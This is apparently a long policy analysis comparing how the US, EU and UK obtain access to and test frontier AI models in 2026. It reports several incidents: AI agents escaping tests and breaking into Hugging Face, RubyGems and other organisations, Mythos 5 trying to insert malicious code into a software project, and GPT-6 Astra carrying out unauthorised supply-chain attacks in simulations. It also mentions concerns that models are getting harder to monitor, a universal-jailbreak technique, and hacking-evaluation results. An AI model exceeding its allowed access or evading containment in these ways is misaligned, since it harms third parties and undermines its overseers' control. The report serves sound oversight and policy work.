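The fairest comparison, three months against one week, still shows a large difference. The export controls directly explain only 18 days of it. They may have caused further delay, because Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the US government to get its models back on the market, and giving one to a foreign agency without checking first would have been risky. But no source confirms that American officials delayed ENISA's access in July or August.

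Negotiating the security terms probably took much of the time. ENISA had not handled a model like Mythos before, and by September it may have been able to reuse some of its Mythos arrangements for Astra. OpenAI had also been talking to the Commission since May, so the week for Astra followed about four months of contact.

Another difference is that OpenAI's customers can use Astra, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. If OpenAI gave ENISA the same version of Astra that its customers use, it conceded very little, because the agency could presumably have bought a subscription. Providing a version with reduced safeguards would have been a much bigger concession.

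Commercial interest may have made OpenAI more willing to grant access. LaCasse notes that competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives while the EU was struggling to get Mythos. OpenAI could win goodwill in Brussels without giving up much, at a time when its main rival was attracting complaints there.

### Defending systems and judging products

European officials have wanted these models for two purposes that need different kinds of access. The first is defence, meaning finding and fixing flaws in their own software before attackers do. Virkkunen gave the economic reason in July, when the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. She said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while advanced AI can create exploits in minutes or hours for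 a fraction of what human experts cost.

Speed and the number of organisations that can use the model matter most for defence. Access for ENISA alone does little for a bank in Milan unless ENISA can pass on the flaws it finds or scan the bank's software itself. According to Schaefer, European banks were among the most alarmed by Mythos because it could quickly expose flaws in the ageing software they still rely on. The largest American banks already had access to the model.

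The second purpose is to judge whether a model is safe enough to sell in the EU. For this, testers need the version that Europeans will use, with and without its safeguards, as well as the developer's own evidence. They also need to look beyond hacking, which is the only one of the four risks named in the Code of Practice that ENISA's expertise covers. This judgement belongs to the AI Office, which can act on what it finds, whereas ENISA can't order a developer to change or withdraw anything.

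The offers in May and June were mainly about defence. Glasswing exists to help organisations find flaws, and Osborne's letter was about protecting infrastructure. But the Commission says that ENISA received Mythos 5 to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities, which is closer to testing than to defence. ENISA may be doing both, and its results could be useful to the AI Office if the terms allow ENISA to share them.

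Some officials thought the focus on Mythos was distracting from simpler defences. At the May hearing, Despina Spanou of DG Connect urged governments not to "forget to do the basics". A hospital that hasn't installed last year's security updates gains little from a model that finds new flaws. Only 21 of the 27 member states had passed national laws to implement NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, according to an industry body that LaCasse cites.

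### What ENISA has not disclosed

The Next Web notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has specified which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. Any result will be hard to interpret without this information, because a model can look less capable than it is when its safeguards are on. Anthropic had also released a successor with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, so ENISA may have been testing a model that other partners were already replacing.

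The conditions of access are also secret, so outsiders don't know whether ENISA uses the model on its own systems or through Anthropic's servers, how long it may keep the model, or whether Anthropic sees what ENISA's testers type. ENISA had published no findings on either model by early December. The Commission has not explained what would happen if the tests uncovered a serious danger. The AI Office could presumably open its own formal evaluation, but the agreement with Anthropic might limit what ENISA can tell the office.

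The power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, and there is no sign that the Commission used that power in ENISA's case. The Next Web, however, presents ENISA's access as an example of regulators using Article 55.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office began using its legal powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the office, writes that the office sent developers a document titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

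The requests covered how developers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models already on the market, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. They went to more than 30 recipients, according to an Agence Europe report that she cites. Virkkunen told European Newsroom in October that some recipients were Chinese. The requests have a broader reach than both ENISA's two negotiated arrangements and the American testing scheme, which leaves out Chinese models.

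The office also opened channels for complaints from whistleblowers and from companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels could matter as much as the requests, because a developer's answers may leave out problems that its employees or customers know about.

### The inquiry into escaped agents

In October, the AI Office turned to specific incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who was relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Euronews first reported the inquiry on 14 October.

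The AI Act's Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, and then contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That question goes beyond the break-ins, because a developer that can't follow a model's reasoning may not notice another escape in time.

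Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Proceedings could end in a fine or in no action.

OpenAI may also have a separate problem over an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software written in Ruby. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the AI Act required. A missing report is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. But the incident happened before the Commission had its enforcement powers, and OpenAI could argue that the duty to report didn't apply to a model in testing.

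### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The Commission holds that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On this view, the developer should have assessed the danger beforehand and contained it, even though the agents escaped during a test.

The opposing argument begins with the Act's research exemption. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", based on concepts such as placing something on the market. Such a law is hard to apply to a model that nobody has sold, even if the model has broken into a real company's computers. He sees no clear consensus on how far the AI Office's powers extend.

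*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials answer that the exemption stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent has effects outside the laboratory, for instance on Hugging Face's European users. The article appeared on a small technology site, so it is weaker evidence than the Commission's own statements. The argument makes sense as policy, because the exemption exists to let companies experiment in private, and a break-in isn't private. It is less secure as a reading of the law, because the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, not on where its effects occur.

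The answer may differ by model. Faisal reports that Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs found three escapes, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If Opus 4.7 was already on sale in Europe at the time, Anthropic could hardly call the test pre-release research. For Mythos 5, the answer would depend largely on whether any European partner had it by then. The unreleased model is the hard case, but the Commission could avoid it for now by concentrating on models that Europeans could already use.

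It could also rely on the Code of Practice, which both companies have signed. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether the companies kept their commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. He considers restricting a model's sale one of the strongest tools in the Act, but a limited one, because a developer can reply that it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify preventive measures, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

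Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that the Commission has the powers it needs but that the AI Office lacks political backing and resources. But when he listed those powers for Soares, he described restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves the disputed case open.

### Has negotiation or law produced more access?

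EU authorities have twice obtained access to American models through negotiation, and never through legal powers. Legal powers have worked better for obtaining information. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered inadequate, and formal requests then produced further replies, though nobody outside the Commission knows how good those replies are.

The comparison slightly favours negotiation over the law, because negotiators had a four-month start. The Commission's powers began on 2 August, and the regulation on how developers must provide access to a model took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. ENISA had both models about a month later. A formal evaluation would have required the Commission to consult the member states and give reasons, so it could easily have taken longer.

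The prospect of Anthropic being forced to give access may also have helped the negotiators. Regnier warned in May that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos if it needed to. Virkkunen also said that access would become mandatory "where necessary", as Pisonero Hernández reported. Anthropic made its offer about two months before the deadline and provided the model about a month after it. The timing is consistent with legal pressure, but Anthropic had other reasons to agree, including the complaints in Parliament and OpenAI's rival offer. The Commission has not said what persuaded the company.

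A serious weakness of negotiated access is that the developer decides what to provide and can refuse next time. In November, three campaign groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use their full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. According to Uuk, they complain that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. A formal evaluation of even one model would show whether the Commission can get the deep access its rules provide for. It would also invite a legal challenge, and an early defeat in court could weaken the Commission's position in later negotiations.

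### Hungary's proposal

Hungary wants to go further than either approach. In October, it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. They would join developers during a model's development and testing, assess its risks, and intervene if necessary. They could even slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*.

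Before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, pointed out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just proposed bringing independent experts into AI development and testing. Tanács considers companies' voluntary commitments insufficient and wants governments to take over such initiatives. He also called for the EU to start negotiating an international agreement.

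Teams inside the companies could have seen the conditions that led to the summer's escapes, such as a test environment with an unintended connection to the internet, which ENISA's testers can't see because they receive a finished model. But a right to halt development would probably need a new law, and perhaps American consent, because the leading developers do most of this work in the United States and the Commission's power over models in testing is already in dispute. Staffing would also be difficult, since placing four experts with each of the six main signatories of the Code would take 24 people, nearly two-thirds of the AI Office's present safety staff.

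The AI Office is exploring a milder version. On 27 November, it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long the experts should stay, what they may publish, and when a developer may delay or redact their findings. The experts would not be EU officials, and the call does not mention any power to stop development.

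This version might not need a new law. Article 55 already requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. If experts came to see embedded evaluation as the state of the art, the AI Office could argue that the most advanced developers should use it. Developers would still choose and probably pay the evaluators, which is why the office is also asking about cooling-off periods and regular rotation.

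## How does Britain test models, and why did Washington ask to go first?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has more staff and money than CAISI, the American testing centre, but no legal power over any company. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October, after British lobbying.

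### What the institute does

Britain founded the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 after hosting the first AI safety summit. The institute says that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their launch, and that in May of that year it had just over 30 technical researchers. It now has more than 100, and £66 million a year in funding. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

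The institute's teams study hacking, chemical and biological misuse, AI's influence on people, and whether AI agents might deceive or sabotage the people overseeing them. Another team attacks safeguards, and in February 2026 it published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. The institute also tests the monitoring that developers use on AI inside their own companies, which testing a finished model would not cover.

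Developers can use the results to fix safeguards before launch, and the institute warns them when their models misbehave during its tests. OpenAI says that on 3 August the institute reported 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did its own analysis after Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). But developers don't have to change or delay a model because of the institute's findings.

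### From timed tasks to a hardened network

The institute measures hacking ability partly by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time at 80 percent reliability was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and the institute said that the newest models were starting to exceed what its tests could measure.

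Those estimates allowed a model only 2.5 million tokens per task. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview 100 million in its simulated networks and found that it was still improving when it reached the limit. The model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation centred on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computing section, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to finish one of the company network simulations, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that nobody was defending that network.

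The institute's hardest simulation so far is called Zero Energy. Earlier networks contained a deliberate way in. For this one, the designers planned for likely attacks, had the security design reviewed, and left no intentional route for an attacker, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model had to find its own way in and exploit it. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off:

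| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 runs; a technical fault stopped the 12th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The results for the two older models come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, but even that would be alarming on a network built to keep attackers out. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

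OpenAI first gave outside users access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it took about ten weeks to go from a model that always failed to one that nearly always succeeded. This is a good argument for testing every major release, because the previous model's results may be a poor guide to the new one's. The results don't show that ordinary customers can attack networks this way, since customers use the models with safeguards on.

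### The American request

The first sign of trouble came on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that it was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release tests left out the British institute. Anthropic didn't explain why, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company did not link the decision to the institute's July findings about Mythos 5.

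Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge offered a likely explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Their sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House didn't respond to Bloomberg or Reuters, and both companies declined to comment.

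The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that both the US government and UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. The official may have meant that the Americans always tested models first and the British followed, still before release. If so, the policy had become stricter by September, because Mythos 5.1 reached American organisations without any British test.

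Anthropic therefore appears to have complied, at least for that model. It wrote in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". It isn't known whether OpenAI complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats the request as covering Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But the companies launched those models on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. By then the institute could presumably use the public versions like any other customer, though that wouldn't give it versions with the safeguards off.

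### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give Britain early access. The British government confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

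Only the British side confirmed this. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters saw the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. It also noted that Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

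UK AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, show that OpenAI had again given the institute a new model with cyber safeguards turned off. The results don't establish whether the institute had the model before its November launch. It is still unclear whether the unpublished August framework has any rule about foreign testers.

### The case for an American first look

The administration's stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The June order gives this some support, because it provides for government access before a model goes to "other trusted partners", and officials could reasonably count a foreign testing institute as one.

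Each additional tester also creates another way for a model to leak or cause an accident. The institute's July incident shows this risk is real, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also escaped from the companies' own tests. American officials might also argue that they would have to deal with the consequences if somebody stole an American model from a foreign agency.

The security argument is a better reason to delay a wide release than to delay British testing. Finding and fixing flaws in American systems can take months, but the American testing window lasts at most 30 days. During that time, a small team of British government testers would add little danger to American networks unless they lost control of the model. If that is the concern, the two governments could agree on security conditions and let both teams test at once.

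### What a second tester adds

When one government insists on testing first, it can unintentionally shut the other out. If American testers took the full 30 days, and British testers then took the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate, a developer would wait about 58 days before giving the model to its first partners. Many developers would probably skip the British test. If the two teams tested at the same time, both could finish within 30 days.

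A second team also finds things the first one misses. If each team has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular weakness in a model's safeguards, one team would miss it 40 percent of the time, but two independent teams would both miss it only 16 percent of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because teams that use similar methods tend to miss the same things. Under an April 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes were supposed to test models jointly and share research, staff and access to models. The September request went against the spirit of that agreement and may have violated its terms.

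UK AISI has only a small advantage over CAISI in experience. Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI also dates from 2023, and the British institute began testing unreleased models only about half a year before the Americans signed their first agreements with developers. Both bodies have changed directors within the past year. They differ more in staff, money and published findings. The NSA may well know more about hacking than either, but it publishes almost nothing about its tests.

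Delay could hurt British defenders as well. Narayan said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham pointed to signs that hackers had used AI to attack the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

### Depending on two permissions

UK AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before release, and the September dispute showed that it also needs Washington not to object. It can build a good relationship with Anthropic over several years and still lose access at an American official's request. The September request had no public legal basis for Britain to challenge. Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

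Even after the dispute, voluntary access has an advantage, because willing developers can provide engineers, explanations and models with reduced safeguards that a reluctant company might be slow to supply. There was little sign in September that the institute was softening its findings to keep this help, which is the usual worry about voluntary access. Four days after Politico's report, it published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI evidently kept working with the institute. This is only one case, and outsiders can't see what the institute chooses not to publish.

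### The Manchester Compact

Burnham was already offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement when the dispute became public. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump at the United Nations. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China.

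He set out the proposal, now called the Manchester Compact, before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). UK AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

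The British government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a practical case for that order. Most of the models Britain wants to test are American, and a British law couldn't stop the US government from restricting their export. A law that developers disliked might also reduce the goodwill the institute relies on.

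But the Compact might not protect British access either. A promise of "independent safety checks" wouldn't necessarily give one country's testers a right to examine another country's models, and Washington could argue that its own agencies already do the checking. Trump has also repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. A British bill could at least require developers to let UK AISI examine models they sell in Britain, which would give the institute a legal claim to cite against an informal American request. If ministers wait for the G20 instead, the institute will probably spend most of 2027 testing models on the same voluntary terms.

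## How do the American and European approaches compare?

American officials can examine a frontier model before any outsider receives it, but only if the developer agrees. The June 2026 order covers only hacking. EU law covers more risks and is binding on developers, but the EU's regulator gets most of its evidence when a model goes on sale. Britain has experienced testers but no legal powers over developers. In practice, the US government restricted more models in 2026 than the EU did.

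### One model in three systems

Suppose an American company is training a closed model that will be very good at hacking. The training takes 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, has testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, and plans to join the American scheme. Training ends on 1 February 2027. The company will give the model to thirty partners on 1 April and release it to the public on 4 May.

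EU officials are the first to hear about a new model, before its training ends. The company must notify the AI Office in Brussels of a model with systemic risk "without delay", according to the European Commission, and at most two weeks after learning that training will cross the systemic-risk threshold. It has no such duty to the US or British government.

That notification also starts a deadline for the company's safety framework, its general plan for handling serious risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to confirm the framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before the model enters the EU market. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must describe whether and how governments influence the company's decisions to release models, so the AI Office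 should receive a written account of how the company handles requests from the White House.

In February, the company's engineers start using the model on their own code. CAISI and UK AISI could begin testing if the company lets them. The Code requires the company to run lighter tests throughout development, but it's disputed whether the Commission may inspect a model at this stage.

The 30-day American window can open on 2 March. The company gives federal agencies access to the model, and they test its hacking abilities. The agencies may share their assessment with the company "as appropriate". UK AISI may be testing the model too, unless the unpublished framework rules that out. Meanwhile, the company hires outside evaluators to meet its commitments under the Code, which cover more than hacking.

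On 1 April, the partners receive the model. If one of them is a bank in Munich, the model has probably entered the EU market, which would make the company's Model Report due that day. If all the partners are American, the report isn't due until May. American officials have been approving developers' lists of partners, so their decision about the Munich bank could determine when the main European duties begin.

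The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it ran its tests. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The Code lets a company redact anything that national security laws require it to withhold. The company might therefore have to leave out what it learned from the NSA's classified benchmark, but it would still have to report its own hacking tests.

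On **4 May**, the model goes on general sale. If this is also its European launch and the company uses the Code's extension, the full Model Report could arrive in late May, about 12 weeks after American testers first got the model. The AI Office would have an interim report in the meantime.

If someone found a way around a model's safeguards after release, the US Commerce Department could send an export control letter and, in effect, take the model off the market worldwide within a day. The European Commission would normally have to find a breach of the rules or evaluate the model first, although it has interim powers for emergencies. British officials could warn the public and ask the company to act.

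The company's options for objecting also differ. The June order gives it no appeal and no rights it could enforce in court, and the law limits judicial review of export controls. In the EU, the company could reply to the Commission's findings, offer commitments or go to the Court of Justice. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives developers, where needed, the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, including written reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond. UK AISI makes no binding decisions for the company to challenge.

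The table covers federal rules in the American column. "Unknown" marks points that the unpublished framework may settle.

| | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told during training? | Nobody | The Commission | Nobody |
| Who must be told at launch? | Nobody under the order. Duties of developers that join: unknown | The AI Office, through the Model Report | Nobody |
| Who may test before partners get the model? | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees. How they divide the work: unknown | The developer must test, usually with outside evaluators. The Commission's power is disputed | UK AISI, if the developer agrees |
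| Who may test after release? | CAISI, by agreement | The AI Office, by law | UK AISI, by agreement |
| Who sees the results? | The testing agencies, and the developer "as appropriate". Anyone else: unknown | The AI Office. The public gets summaries where necessary | The developer. The public sees selected results |
| Who can stop or withdraw the model? | Nobody under the order. The Commerce Department, through export controls. What follows a bad test result: unknown | The Commission, normally after finding a problem | Nobody, under any AI law |
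| How can the developer contest a decision? | No appeal under the order. Any internal procedure: unknown | By replying, offering commitments or going to court | It can decline to take part |

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not disclose when companies would start using the framework. Some unknowns may be gaps, because a seven-page document probably doesn't settle everything.

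### What the differences mean in practice

American timing is better for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack, since officials can find out what the model can do and warn banks and hospitals before its release. Even a thorough report that reaches Brussels on launch day is too late for such warnings.

For most other dangers, the European system covers more. If the imagined model were also good at designing pathogens, American testing for that would depend on CAISI's voluntary agreement with the company. In Europe, the Code would require the company to assess the danger and give the AI Office its evidence. Officials could also use that evidence a year later to check whether the company had kept its promises.

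The European system is also easier for developers to predict. A developer can read the rules, estimate how many computing operations its training will use, and work out which duties will apply. In the United States, it can't know in advance whether the NSA will designate its model as covered. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to start assessing their models' hacking abilities and to consider which staff will need security clearances. It also warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting federal cybersecurity help.

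The leading developers and most of their staff are in the United States, which gives Washington an advantage that no European law can match. Washington reportedly wanted to test models before Britain did "because they're American companies", as Stan quotes it. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market, which is worth a lot of money to developers. But withdrawing a model from the EU wouldn't stop a criminal elsewhere from using it to attack a hospital in Lyon. For hacking in particular, a European recall might mostly take the model away from European defenders.

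### Does America innovate while Europe regulates?

People often say that America innovates and Europe regulates. The best models are American, and the saying fairly describes the written rules. Based on the text of the June order, Levi and colleagues call the American position "comparatively light-touch" next to the EU's binding duties.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the White House then got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. By the end of that month, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee was calling the American system de facto licensing (Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The export controls also cut off customers in Europe, though no European authority is known to have cut off their access to a frontier model.

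When asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By early December, the Commission had announced no recall, restriction or fine under its rules for general-purpose models, but its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing.

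The comparison is a little unfair to Washington, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until 2 August and couldn't have recalled Fable in June. Four months is also a short time for a regulator that has to gather evidence and let a company reply.

Political pressure from the US may make the Commission more cautious. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. There is no evidence that this has changed any decision about AI models. But the Commission must know that recalling a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than fining Google did.

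### American states have adopted some European ideas

Three American states have passed laws that resemble the EU's rules more than the June order. These laws rely on published plans and incident reports instead of government tests.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The federal order largely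 doesn't cover internal use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. The act will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers.

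Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires a developer to give officials a model for testing or to wait for approval. The Illinois audits come closest to the outside evaluation in the EU's Code, but a yearly audit could easily miss a model that launched two months after the last one. Their penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. The EU could fine a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover up to 3 percent of that, or €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

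Incident reporting shows how these rules overlap. Suppose the imagined model escapes a test and breaks into a cloud company with customers in Paris and New York, and the developer finds out on Monday 7 June 2027:

| Rules | First report due | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 10 June | The break-in is a critical safety incident |
| EU Code of Practice | 12 June | It is a serious cybersecurity breach |
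| California's SB 53 | 22 June | It is a critical safety incident and nobody is in imminent danger |

California's definition mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that only exposed customers' data might not count. The Code covers serious cyber breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. It also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved.

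The Trump administration could defeat the state laws in court, or Congress could suspend them. If the laws survive, the largest American developers will have to publish safety plans in the United States as well as prepare them for the EU. The extra cost should be modest for a company that has already written its EU plan.

### Which design works better?

Supporters of the American design argue that it prepares the country for dangerous models without a new law that would soon be out of date. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the June order imperfect but "a step in the right direction", according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. He objected to the lack of clear criteria for covered models and to the government's involvement in decisions. Clear public criteria would answer part of that objection, but the scheme's dependence on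 developers' cooperation would be harder to fix, because a company that hides a dangerous result or doesn't ask whether its model is covered breaks no rule in the order.

Early access still gives defenders a head start, which is a convincing reason for a narrow scheme that warns them but a much less convincing one for letting officials decide privately who may use a model and when.

The argument for the European design is that it holds every large developer to a common minimum. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. Most of the leading American developers have since signed it, so that condition is largely met, at least formally.

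Signing does not guarantee compliance. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post". According to Uuk, the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing use and test results. Without such checks, a careless developer's report could look much like a careful one's. The break-in happened before the Commission could punish anyone, so it shows how the duties worked without enforcement. The current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test of those duties.

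Some Americans want to adopt part of the European approach. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The usual objection is that reporting rules take up engineers' time during an emergency. Short first reports with details to follow, as in the Code, would reduce that problem. Mandatory reporting would also help with accidents that happen while a developer is still building or testing a model, which pre-release testing is least able to prevent.

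Britain defends voluntary testing on different grounds. On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent tests, warning that a law passed by Britain alone could restrict access to technology developed abroad (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). The concern is reasonable for a medium-sized market. The EU's experience is some evidence against it, since American developers still sell their models there under binding rules, but they would lose far more by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain. Reynolds's argument also leaves out the weakness exposed by the September dispute, when Britain nearly lost early access without passing any law.

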